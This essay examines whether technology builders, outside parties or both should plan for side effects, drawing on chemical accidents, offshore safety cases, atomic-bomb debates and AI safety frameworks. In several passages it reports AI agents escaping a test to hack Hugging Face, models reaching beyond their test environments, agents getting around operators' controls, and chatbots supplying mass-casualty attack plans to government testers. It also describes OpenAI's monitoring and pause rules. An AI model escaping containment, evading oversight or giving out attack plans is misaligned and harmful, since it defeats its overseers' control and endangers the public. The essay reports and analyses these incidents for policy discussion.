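# Who should plan for a technology's side effects: its builders, outside parties, or both

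## What planning for side effects involves

A side effect of a technology is a harm to other people that its maker does not intend. The term covers accidents, misuse by customers, and wider disruption such as lost jobs. People disagree about whether the builder, outside parties, or both should plan for these harms. The builder is the company or research group that designs and produces the technology, usually called the "developer" in artificial intelligence. Outside parties are everyone who feels the effects, or has to deal with them, without having built the technology, including governments, regulators, banks, hospitals and towns.

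A chemical works beside a town illustrates the difficulty. On 28 August 2008 a pressure vessel exploded at a pesticide works in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers and starting a fire that burned for more than four hours. Bayer CropScience, which had bought the site in 2002, ran the works but had not designed all of it, so "builder" here includes a company that owns and operates a plant. A tank about 70 feet from the vessel survived. It held methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

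Bayer could have prevented the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) that staff restarted the unit before testing the equipment and with too little training on a new control system. They also bypassed an interlock, an automatic lock that should have kept them from feeding pesticide residue into the vessel until it was hot enough to break the residue down safely. Sheriffs and fire chiefs had no control over these decisions.

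Bayer's fire brigade reached the fire within minutes, but outside the plant the company depended on public officials, because it could not close an interstate highway or tell a town to stay indoors. The police closed the roads. The county's emergency management director advised more than 40,000 residents to shelter where they were. He had almost no information, because the guard at Bayer's gate had orders to share only what the company's incident commander had approved. Bayer's staff maintained that the fire was consuming everything toxic. They assumed that the methyl isocyanate monitors in the unit were working, but the monitors were not. The shelter order went out 46 minutes after the blast for the immediate area and after about an hour for the wider valley.

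### Five tasks

Planning for side effects involves five tasks. Somebody has to foresee the harm, prevent it where possible, prepare for cases where prevention fails, respond when harm occurs, and pay for both the damage and the precautions. The OECD (2023), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides the work similarly in its guide to chemical accidents, which calls for one emergency plan for the site and another for the area around it. The guide gives owners and operators primary responsibility for safety. It leaves out long-term clean-up, which can be a large part of the cost.

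One party need not take on all five. At Institute, foresight came from both the engineers, who knew the mechanism, and the neighbours, who knew what was at stake for them. Bayer's own hazard analysis had noted the importance of sampling the liquid going into the vessel, in case it held too much pesticide. But the written procedure did not call for that sample, and the pipework had no point at which to take one. Since Bhopal, many people in the valley had pressed successive owners to cut or eliminate methyl isocyanate.

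Bayer also paid for effects outside its plant. Homes and businesses as far as seven miles away reported damage, and the company received 57 claims totaling about $37,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bayer CropScience to Enhance Safeguards at Chemical Facilities in Four States* describes a $5.6 million settlement reached seven years later. Only $975,000 of it was a penalty. Bayer committed about $4.23 million to protecting the local river and to emergency preparedness in Institute, including radios, equipment and training for the fire and police departments, so the company paid for preparation that the town would carry out.

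In AI, too, the knowledge needed for these tasks is spread across different parties. Foresight about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, is one example. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) reported that a handful of companies hold the technical expertise and the US government is catching up, but that the private sector lacks expertise in national security. A developer may know best what its model can do, while an intelligence agency may know best who would want to abuse it.

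Experts on AI risk also distinguish the people at risk from the people they expect to act. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, with a chance to read one another's reasons and revise. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the vulnerability of users and the affected public at 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but rated the affected public's responsibility at only 2 or 3 for most risks. They rated the responsibility of both general-purpose model developers and governments at 4 or 5. Because the experts rated responsibility for "addressing" a risk as a single job, the ratings don't show which of these two should foresee the harm, prepare for it or pay for it.

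### Prevention and preparedness

Two of the five tasks need more care, because people often run them together. Prevention lowers the chance that a harm occurs. Preparedness lowers the damage when it does. In the simplest model, expected harm is one multiplied by the other:

expected harm = chance of the event × damage if it happens

Suppose a leak has a one in a hundred chance of happening each year and would injure 500 people, which makes five expected injuries a year. Better valves that halve the chance would cut that to 2.5, and so would a warning system that halves the number of people hurt.

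The two count equally in the arithmetic, but they fail in different ways. Prevention mostly works against events that somebody foresaw. At Institute, the operators believed from experience that there would be little pesticide in the system so early in a restart, so they skipped the tests that would have shown otherwise. A shelter order does not depend on that belief being right, but it does require somebody outside to know that there is a cloud, and preferably what is in it.

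Whether a measure counts as prevention or preparedness also depends on the harm in question. A steel shield around the methyl isocyanate tank counted as preparedness for an explosion, since it did not make one less likely, but as prevention of a poison gas leak. The Board later calculated that the shield would have protected the tank from a direct hit by the flying vessel, although a hit near the top of the frame could have pushed the frame against a pipe and perhaps released the gas. Anyone who says that builders should handle prevention and towns should handle preparedness therefore has to say which event they mean.

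### An outside check is not an own plan

People debating this question, especially about AI, also often confuse an outside check with an outside party's own plan. An outside check is an audit or test of the builder's plan by someone else. An outside party writes and pays for its own plan, and can carry it out without the builder's consent. A government that tests a company's product learns something about the company's precautions, but it still has to decide what its own hospitals and police will do if those precautions fail.

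The county around Institute had an emergency plan but no power to check the plant's safety work. Federal law required the plant to give the local emergency planning committee the information it needed, but did not authorise the committee to review the plant's safety programme or take part in its hazard reviews. The plan was not fully independent of industry, since local companies belong to the committee and members help to fund it, but the county could act on it without Bayer's agreement, and did. The plan was also flawed. Its basic text covered only government bodies and left out the role of the plant's owner, and two annexes contradicted the basic text on who takes command. On the night of the accident, three separate emergency centres opened, which added to the confusion.

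Since 1999, Contra Costa County in California has required its refineries and chemical plants to submit safety plans, which the county audits and backs up with inspections. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), the Board's chair credited this programme with a dramatic fall in the county's accident rate, and the Board urged West Virginia to set up something similar. The chair inferred this effect from the trend, without comparing the county with others. Even if the chair is right, inspections that make an explosion less likely don't help to clear a road after one.

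A news story about AI in November 2026 involved both. Carey (2026), in *GAO*, reported that the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, had tested four major chatbots and obtained plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the power grid. This test was an outside check. Carey was writing for firefighters and ambulance crews, and asked what they should now train for, which is a matter for their own plans. If all four chatbots refused every such request next year, the check would find no problems, but the ambulance crews would be no better trained.

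The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, likewise argues that "reporting is not response". California, New York and the European Union now require AI companies to report incidents, but no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Some government documents advise builders on their plans, rather than checking those plans or setting out the government's own. In October 2026 three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as practices for developers to follow during training and evaluation. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, is considering broader guidance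 on harm from misuse and malfunction as a second part of its general handbook on incidents.

The US National Cyber Incident Response Plan is a better example of an outside party having a full plan of its own. Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* describes how government agencies would coordinate after a major attack, whoever made the software that failed. The plan dates from 2016, and the government published a draft update in December 2024. China has gone further on AI. According to The Strategist, its February 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security as a potential national disaster alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks.

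### Who can still act

Side effects also differ in who can still do something about them. For deciding who should plan, sorting them this way is more useful than sorting by what went wrong, which is a common way to sort AI incidents. For example, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop, separates attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. Sorting by who can still act gives roughly four groups.

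Some side effects come from a technology's design, and only the builder can remove them. The owner of the Institute plant kept methyl isocyanate there to make pesticides. Neighbours could object, and a regulator might have forbidden it, but the company had to change the process. After the explosion Bayer spent more than $25 million on changes that included cutting its stock, and in January 2011 it announced that it would stop using the chemical. An AI counterpart is sycophancy, which Raunak and Cihon list among malfunctions. It is a model's habit of agreeing with its user, sometimes to the point of encouraging delusions. Users can learn to be wary of it, but the developer has to retrain the model.

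Other side effects depend on how customers use the product, and many people can help reduce these. A car maker can fit better brakes, but Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, attribute the fall in British pedestrian deaths partly to government speed limits and road safety campaigns. Their AI example is a criminal who uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The developer can block such requests and close the account. The target company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, and restrict who may open sensitive files.

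A builder can do much less about side effects once copies of its technology have spread. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, point out that releasing one is irreversible. Websites can take copies down, but nobody can recall the copies already on private computers or make their owners install a fix. The developer's best chance to limit harm is before release. Removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Carbon dioxide emissions are similarly hard to reverse. A power company can emit less next year, but it has no practical way to recapture what it has already released, so everyone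 else is largely left to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adapting to climate change.

A harm can move from one group to another. While a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can cut off a fraudster's access. If the developer or a thief publishes the model's parameters, the developer can no longer stop the same fraud.

Finally, some side effects work through the whole economy. If AI systems take over much of the work in an occupation, no single developer can undo the loss by changing its own product, because its competitors sell similar ones. Bengio and colleagues list four measures: monitoring which occupations are at risk, unemployment insurance, training partnerships between government and business, and retraining. Outside parties run most of these. Shipping containers similarly eliminated most of the work of loading cargo by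 hand from the 1960s on, and container makers had no way to find the dockers new jobs.

A builder that cannot prevent job losses could still pay towards retraining, and a government that cannot redesign a product can forbid its sale, but being able to act does not mean having a duty to. People therefore disagree about who should plan. Some would leave the planning to builders, and others would have builders get on with building while society adapts to the results. A third group thinks outside parties need their own plans, whatever the builders do, and a fourth thinks the law should require a plan from each side and link the two. They disagree mainly about who foresees harm best, who acts on what they foresee, whether outsiders can plan in time, and who may decide which risks are acceptable.

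## The case that builders should do the planning

People who would leave the planning to builders give three reasons. The builder knows the design best. It controls the design, so it can remove a fault before the technology reaches the public. And it should pay for any remaining harm, because it takes the profits and because a company that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

Each step depends on the others. A company that knows about a fault may leave it in place if it doesn't have to pay for the harm, and a company that has to pay for faults it can't fix can only buy insurance.

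### Knowledge and control

On 6 July 1988, flammable condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform that Occidental ran in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the day shift had removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance and covered the gap with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Occidental had a system of written permits to prevent such mistakes, but its staff had grown lax about following it. A government inspector had visited the month before and missed the problem. Cullen considered such visits too superficial to show whether the platform was safe.

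In 1990 Cullen recommended requiring operators to prove their own safety. Since 1992 British regulations have required each offshore operator to write a safety case, a document in which it argues, with evidence, that its platform is safe. The operator has to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It also has to describe how it manages safety from day to day and show that the crew could shelter and escape if everything else failed. The operator may not run the platform until the regulator accepts the safety case.

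Safety cases have an advantage over ordinary rules because the operator has to spot the hazards. A regulator can only write a rule against a danger it has thought of, but an operator that leaves a danger out of its safety case has failed to do its job, even if no rule mentions that danger. The regulator provides an outside check by deciding whether to accept the safety case, but the operator is still responsible for the plan.

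Cullen built on a principle Britain had adopted in the 1970s. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens reported that the country had nine groups of workplace safety statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations. The committee thought so much law encouraged people to see safety as the inspectors' job, and said that the primary responsibility lay with those who create the risks and those who work with them. In 1974 Parliament passed an Act that requires employers to protect neighbours as well as staff, so far as is reasonably practicable, and puts duties on the designers and makers of equipment.

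Robens's own career shows how the principle can fail. He chaired the National Coal Board in 1966, when a waste tip that the Board owned and controlled slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children at school. A tribunal blamed the Board, which had no policy for keeping its tips stable.

Safety cases can fail too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, had recently helped produce a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Requiring builders to write a safety case makes them responsible for looking for dangers, but somebody still has to check that they did.

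### Paying for the harm

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, supplied the economic part of the argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed that accident law should minimize the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. Courts rarely know either figure, so he advised them to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have avoided it most cheaply.

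Suppose leaks from a chemical works do £1 million of damage to a town each year. The company could stop them by spending £200,000 a year on valves, or the residents could protect themselves with alarms and sealed rooms for £600,000. The company will buy the valves if it has to pay for the damage. If the residents bear their own losses, they will spend three times as much on alarms and sealed rooms for the same protection. They would do better to pool their money and pay the company to fit the valves, but thousands of households seldom manage to agree on such a deal.

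The court only has to choose the party best placed to compare the costs and act on the result, so it never has to work out what valves cost. This usually favours putting the loss on the builder, which has the drawings and the accident records. There is a further reason in AI, where a developer can train its model once to refuse a dangerous request from any customer, while those customers' possible victims would each have to protect themselves.

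But the builder isn't always the cheapest avoider. If the valves cost £1.5 million a year, the residents would be the cheapest avoiders, and on cost alone the loss should stay with them. Many people would call that unjust, and Calabresi treated justice as a separate test that any system of accident law has to pass. Sometimes the cheapest avoider is a third party. When a fraudster uses AI to write a convincing message, it may be easier for the victim's bank to stop the payment than for the AI's developer to recognise the message. Since 2024 Britain has required banks to refund most victims of this kind of fraud.

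Calabresi's argument therefore supports planning by builders where they can prevent harm cheaply, which is often but not always the case. It also depends on the builder being able to pay for the damage, and the threat of a lawsuit weakens once the damage could exceed everything the builder owns.

### The duties of makers

Some people base the same conclusion on duty rather than cost. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that older ethics dealt with neighbours and the near future because human action reached no further, whereas modern technology can harm people who are not yet born. He thought this power creates a duty to the people exposed to it, much as a parent has a duty to a child who can offer nothing in return. The duty includes finding out the technology's distant effects. When forecasts conflict, Jonas would give more weight to the bad one.

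On this view, a builder cannot excuse itself by saying it never looked into its product's side effects, because its power over the design obliged it to look. Jonas does not fully support having builders plan alone, however. He addressed his principle mainly to public policy, and his two models of responsibility were the parent and the statesman. A government that can permit or forbid a technology also has power over it.

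Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has observed that civil engineers don't have a separate field for bridges that stay up, because keeping a bridge up is part of building it. On this view, an AI developer that hands safety to somebody else hasn't finished the job. The comparison works well for malfunctions but poorly for economic effects, since a sound bridge can still put ferry operators out of work.

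Others want to leave these decisions to researchers because they think nobody else is competent to make them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent essays, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. Many researchers mocked the decision. Soon afterwards, the essay *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is Best Left to Researchers* defended the company's right to make it. According to the essay, policymakers move too slowly and understand too little of the technology, and journalists have an incentive to sensationalise it. It says researchers should therefore think about social effects themselves during basic research and discuss them in their papers, as social scientists often do.

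The essay makes a stronger case for the weaknesses of politicians than for the strengths of researchers. It concedes that AI researchers do not normally reject good work because of its likely effects on society, and that AI ethics has had little influence on how the technology develops. Researchers also do not usually have the final say inside a company, as the best-known example of a builder's plan shows.

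### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one, including companies in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the same basic pattern as OpenAI's. In both, the company names in advance the level of ability at which a model could do severe harm, and tests whether its models have reached it.

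OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI ability that could cause severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from this version because it did not fit that definition, and said that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions. So even a company that accepts the duty to plan leaves some side effects to others.

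Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

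OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the score as a minimum, since attackers may find better methods later. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing, such as trials by outside experts.

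If it has crossed one, staff list the ways the harm could happen. For each, they choose a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a pass mark. The Group then judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

The Critical cyber threshold stayed theoretical until August 2026, when OpenAI tested a new model called Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and paused any work on it that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

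OpenAI had another reason for caution: some of its AI agents had recently broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to both events. It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold.

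OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first warning.

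This is good evidence for the first two steps of the builders' case. No outsider could have halted the training, and OpenAI knew about Astra's abilities before anyone else. It acted even though doing so hurt its own interests.

The episode also shows how much the plan left open. The framework's rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The company set the threshold in 2025 without deciding what those safeguards would be, and it worked out much of this when it already had the model. It also ran the tests, judged the results and approved the release, though it promised to let government agencies and some safety organisations test the model too.

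Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. A builder planning alone has little reason to consider how its preventive measures make it harder for others to prepare.

### What specialists think

The survey of AI specialists by Saeri and colleagues, conducted from September to November 2025, gives the builders' case broad but partial support. The panel held developers of general-purpose AI highly responsible for nearly all 24 risks. One expert's reason was that developers decide the design and default settings. Another compared them to social media platforms, arguing that it is better to intervene with the platforms than with millions of individual users.

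The panel held governments about as responsible as the companies, and one panellist held them more responsible. The ratings therefore suggest that specialists would reject a system in which builders planned alone. Saeri and colleagues also point out that safeguards inside a model cannot settle who gains from AI or who loses work to it. They assign such questions to competition policy, labour protection and government.

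A high score is hard to interpret because the survey's definition of responsibility combined a duty to lead, the skills and resources to act, and a part in causing the harm. A company might score 4 for causing a problem it cannot fix, or for being able to fix a problem other people cause. The panel was also partly self-selected. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form, and all participants chose which risks they knew enough about to rate. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than other experts do. That would probably affect the panel's estimates of danger more than its views on who should act.

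A larger gap is that the researchers did not ask which measures would work. Even assuming that companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for five of the 24 risks, including cyberattacks and weapons. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts agree that developers should act, but they seem far from confident that ordinary measures will be enough.

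### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the United States government accepted much of the case that builders should plan for their technology's side effects. By then, three of the largest AI companies had disclosed incidents in which their models got into outside systems or reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Its first principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

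The companies agreed to four layers of control. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December they set dates for them, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Layer | What each company does by when |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
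| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord has no legal force. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the president called it "morally binding" and that his administration still holds companies responsible for policing themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law later might make sense.

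The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or single method of testing, so two companies could pass very different examinations. The wording on boards is also weak, since the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes.

An offshore operator cannot run its platform if the regulator rejects its safety case, but a company that signed the accord can carry on after a bad audit because the auditor reports to the company's own board. The accord takes from Robens the idea that those who create a risk should manage it, but leaves out the regulator with the power to stop them from operating. None of the accord's four layers deals with side effects such as lost jobs, or with what a hospital should do if a model helps somebody attack it.

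### Many builders

One objection is that a builder's plan does not bind other builders. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If five developers each had a 2% chance a year of letting a dangerous model escape from its tests, the chance of at least one escape would be about 9.6% a year. If one of them halved its own risk, the total would fall to about 8.7%, a small reduction that no rival could cancel.

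Protection against misuse depends largely on the developer with the weakest plan. If four developers' models refuse to help with a cyberattack and a fifth developer's equally capable model doesn't, the attacker will use the fifth. The other four developers' plans may still slow the attacker down.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is Best Left to Researchers* acknowledges that OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 would only slightly raise the cost of building a similar model. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates released their own version, and in November OpenAI published the original in full.

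OpenAI's framework now lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit the damage, but a careless competitor can still lower the standard at a careful company. Anthropic has already narrowed some of the commitments in its own framework.

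Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears all of the competitive loss, while everyone shares the benefit. The accord eases the pressure among its six signatories, who can at least see one another making the same promises. But six other companies on METR's list of those with safety frameworks, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

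Defenders of the builders' case have a good answer, which is to make the duty compulsory. Robens never meant responsibility to be optional, and the safety case applies to every operator in British waters, careful or not. Builders would still write the plans. OpenAI already writes its own, and in May it published a separate document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). But a compulsory duty works only where the law can be enforced. The operator of a platform in the British North Sea has to satisfy the British regulator or shut it down, whereas a fraudster in Manchester can use any foreign model whose developer will serve him, or download one and run it at home.

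## The case that builders should build and society should adapt

No country's laws reach every builder, so some people conclude that society should stop relying on builders to plan for how others use their technology. Builders would make things that work, and everybody else would decide how to use them, find out what goes wrong, and develop the laws, insurance and habits that limit the damage.

In the 1940s, physicists defended this division of labour by arguing that inventing something doesn't give anyone the right, or the ability, to decide how others use it. Later writers relied more on the claim that societies become safe by trying things, making mistakes and recovering. The two arguments need different evidence. Physicists may well be poor judges of politics, but that doesn't show that anyone else will adapt in time.

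### The physicists' argument

On 2 November 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had just resigned as director of the Los Alamos laboratory, spoke to the scientists who had built the atomic bomb there. In the speech, *Farewell, Los Alamos* (1945), he said the motives people had given for joining the project, including curiosity and fear that the enemy would get the bomb first, were all true. But he said the real reason was "organic necessity", because a scientist believes it is good to give mankind as much power over the world as possible and to let mankind deal with it "according to its lights and its values".

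Oppenheimer left the decision to mankind, but he expected scientists to help make it, so that line is less of a disclaimer than it sounds when read alone. In the same speech, he proposed a joint international commission on atomic energy, large exchanges of scientists between countries, and an agreement to make no bombs. He also warned against colleagues who wanted to hand the weapons to the United Nations and get back to physics.

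Two years later, in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) sounded less hopeful. He said he would not argue against scientists taking responsibility for the fruits of their work, but he thought their efforts had achieved very little and always would. He thought no scientist could work out what a piece of research would eventually do for other people. At worst, he said, talk of responsibility gives scientists an excuse to meddle in subjects they know nothing about. In the same lecture, he said that physicists "have known sin", so he evidently felt guilt, but he didn't think it made anyone competent.

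In October 1945, Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer, blamed the bomb on "the government and people who called for its creation", according to *Prof Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). In a 1947 essay, "Scientists and Social Responsibility", he argued that holding scientists responsible for the uses of their work was unfair, since nobody expects an iron miner to make sure that no one turns the ore into weapons. He added that scientists who had to forecast every use of their work and lobby against the bad ones would have no time left for science.

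*Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) explains that the philosopher Heather Douglas finds a strong and a weak argument in Bridgman. The strong argument is that knowledge is worth any sacrifice, which hardly anyone would accept. The weak one is that the burden on science would outweigh the harm it prevented. Douglas answers the weak argument with the first atomic test, in 1945, before which physicists had to consider whether the explosion might set off a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Thinking about the consequences was part of doing the experiment competently, and it didn't stop the research.

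Bridgman's own conduct was more cautious than his essay. During the war he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under extreme pressure, which contributed to the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In 1946 he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the tests planned at Bikini Atoll. He worried that the argument that the ocean would not explode might be weak, and that the public might suppress science altogether if it learned that scientists had taken such a risk. Jalloh reconciles the essay with Bridgman's conduct by pointing out that he objected to society imposing responsibility on scientists, but not to scientists taking it on voluntarily. That rule may suit a professor working alone, but it lets a company decide for itself how much care to take.

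In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that outsiders couldn't steer science even if they had the right to. He compared researchers to people assembling a huge jigsaw in sight of one another. Each watches for the next piece that fits, so the group does far better than its cleverest member could alone, whereas a central director would limit it to one person's ability. To show how little anyone can foresee, he recalled a BBC programme in January 1945 on which a questioner asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic bombs exploded seven months later.

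The example shows less than Polanyi thought. The physicist Leo Szilard had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and by January 1945 thousands of people were building the bomb. Polanyi and Russell could not name a use largely because the project was secret. Polanyi is right that Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb in 1905. But Polanyi expressly excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and the main AI developers are companies with products to sell.

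### A reply from the same project

Szilard and six other scientists at the University of Chicago had already answered much of this argument in June 1945, before the United States had used the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired their committee. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) accepted that scientists had once been able to "disclaim direct responsibility" for the uses of their discoveries. They thought nuclear weapons had changed this because the danger was far greater and scientists could no longer promise a defence against it. They were also among the few people who knew about the danger, and a society can't adapt to a danger its members don't know about.

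The Franck Report of June 1945 considered adaptation. It estimated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles or more. If international agreement failed, the United States would therefore have to scatter its factories and city dwellers until no area of that size was worth attacking. The report called the difficulties "staggering". It also estimated that other countries could overcome the American head start in only three or four years, and it called for experts to begin studying dispersal at once. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the report.

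Franck and colleagues said they had a duty to warn the government, but they did not claim a right to decide what it should do. They recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on anyone. Five days after their report, Oppenheimer and three other scientific advisers told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The advisers added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions, even though they had just given advice on one.

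A division of labour in which builders warn and governments decide is easier to defend than one in which builders simply build, but it depends on governments heeding the warnings.

### Learning from mistakes

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked which method of dealing with danger makes people safer, rather than who has the duty to plan for side effects. He compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He argued that resilience is usually better.

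He argued that nobody can list every danger in advance. A town that spends its whole budget guarding against the ten accidents it can imagine has nothing left for an eleventh, while fire engines and nurses help with nearly any accident. He also argued that refusing a new technology can preserve an old danger it would have replaced, and that some risks reduce others. Jogging, for example, slightly raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it for the rest of the week.

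Wildavsky especially criticized what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something until they can prove it harmless. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about his book, quotes his objection that without new errors "there is also less new learning". He also borrowed a finding from ecology that animal populations in stable climates cope worse with rare extremes. He thought societies that suppress every small shock might weaken in the same way.

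The argument works only if people survive their mistakes. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, he and Weiner had put the condition more sharply in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), writing that where the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". Errors therefore have to be small and reversible, and people have to notice them fairly soon. Asbestos workers often fell ill decades after breathing the dust, and by then builders had put asbestos in millions of homes.

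Reversibility matters because people can use the lesson of an error only if they can recover from it. Each recoverable failure can make the next trial safer, so the risk per trial falls as people learn. If each trial of a technology has a 1% chance of causing an error that nobody can recover from, the chance of at least one such error in 50 trials is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or just under 40%.

Wildavsky's test gives different results for different uses of AI. If a chatbot gives a customer bad tax advice, the customer loses some money and the company can fix the model. Publishing a model's parameters is irreversible, although the harm may still be small. If a model helps someone make a contagious disease, the harm may be both large and irreversible. The test doesn't work for AI as a whole, though many people on both sides try to apply it that way.

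### How cars became safer

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, applied the idea to AI in a June 2026 essay. He argued that society learns to live with a technology by using it, as it did with cars.

The history of car safety in the United States gives this case some support. Deaths per 100 million miles of driving fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, before the federal government had set general safety standards for cars. Roads, drivers and hospitals all improved over that time. By 2019 the rate was about 1.1.

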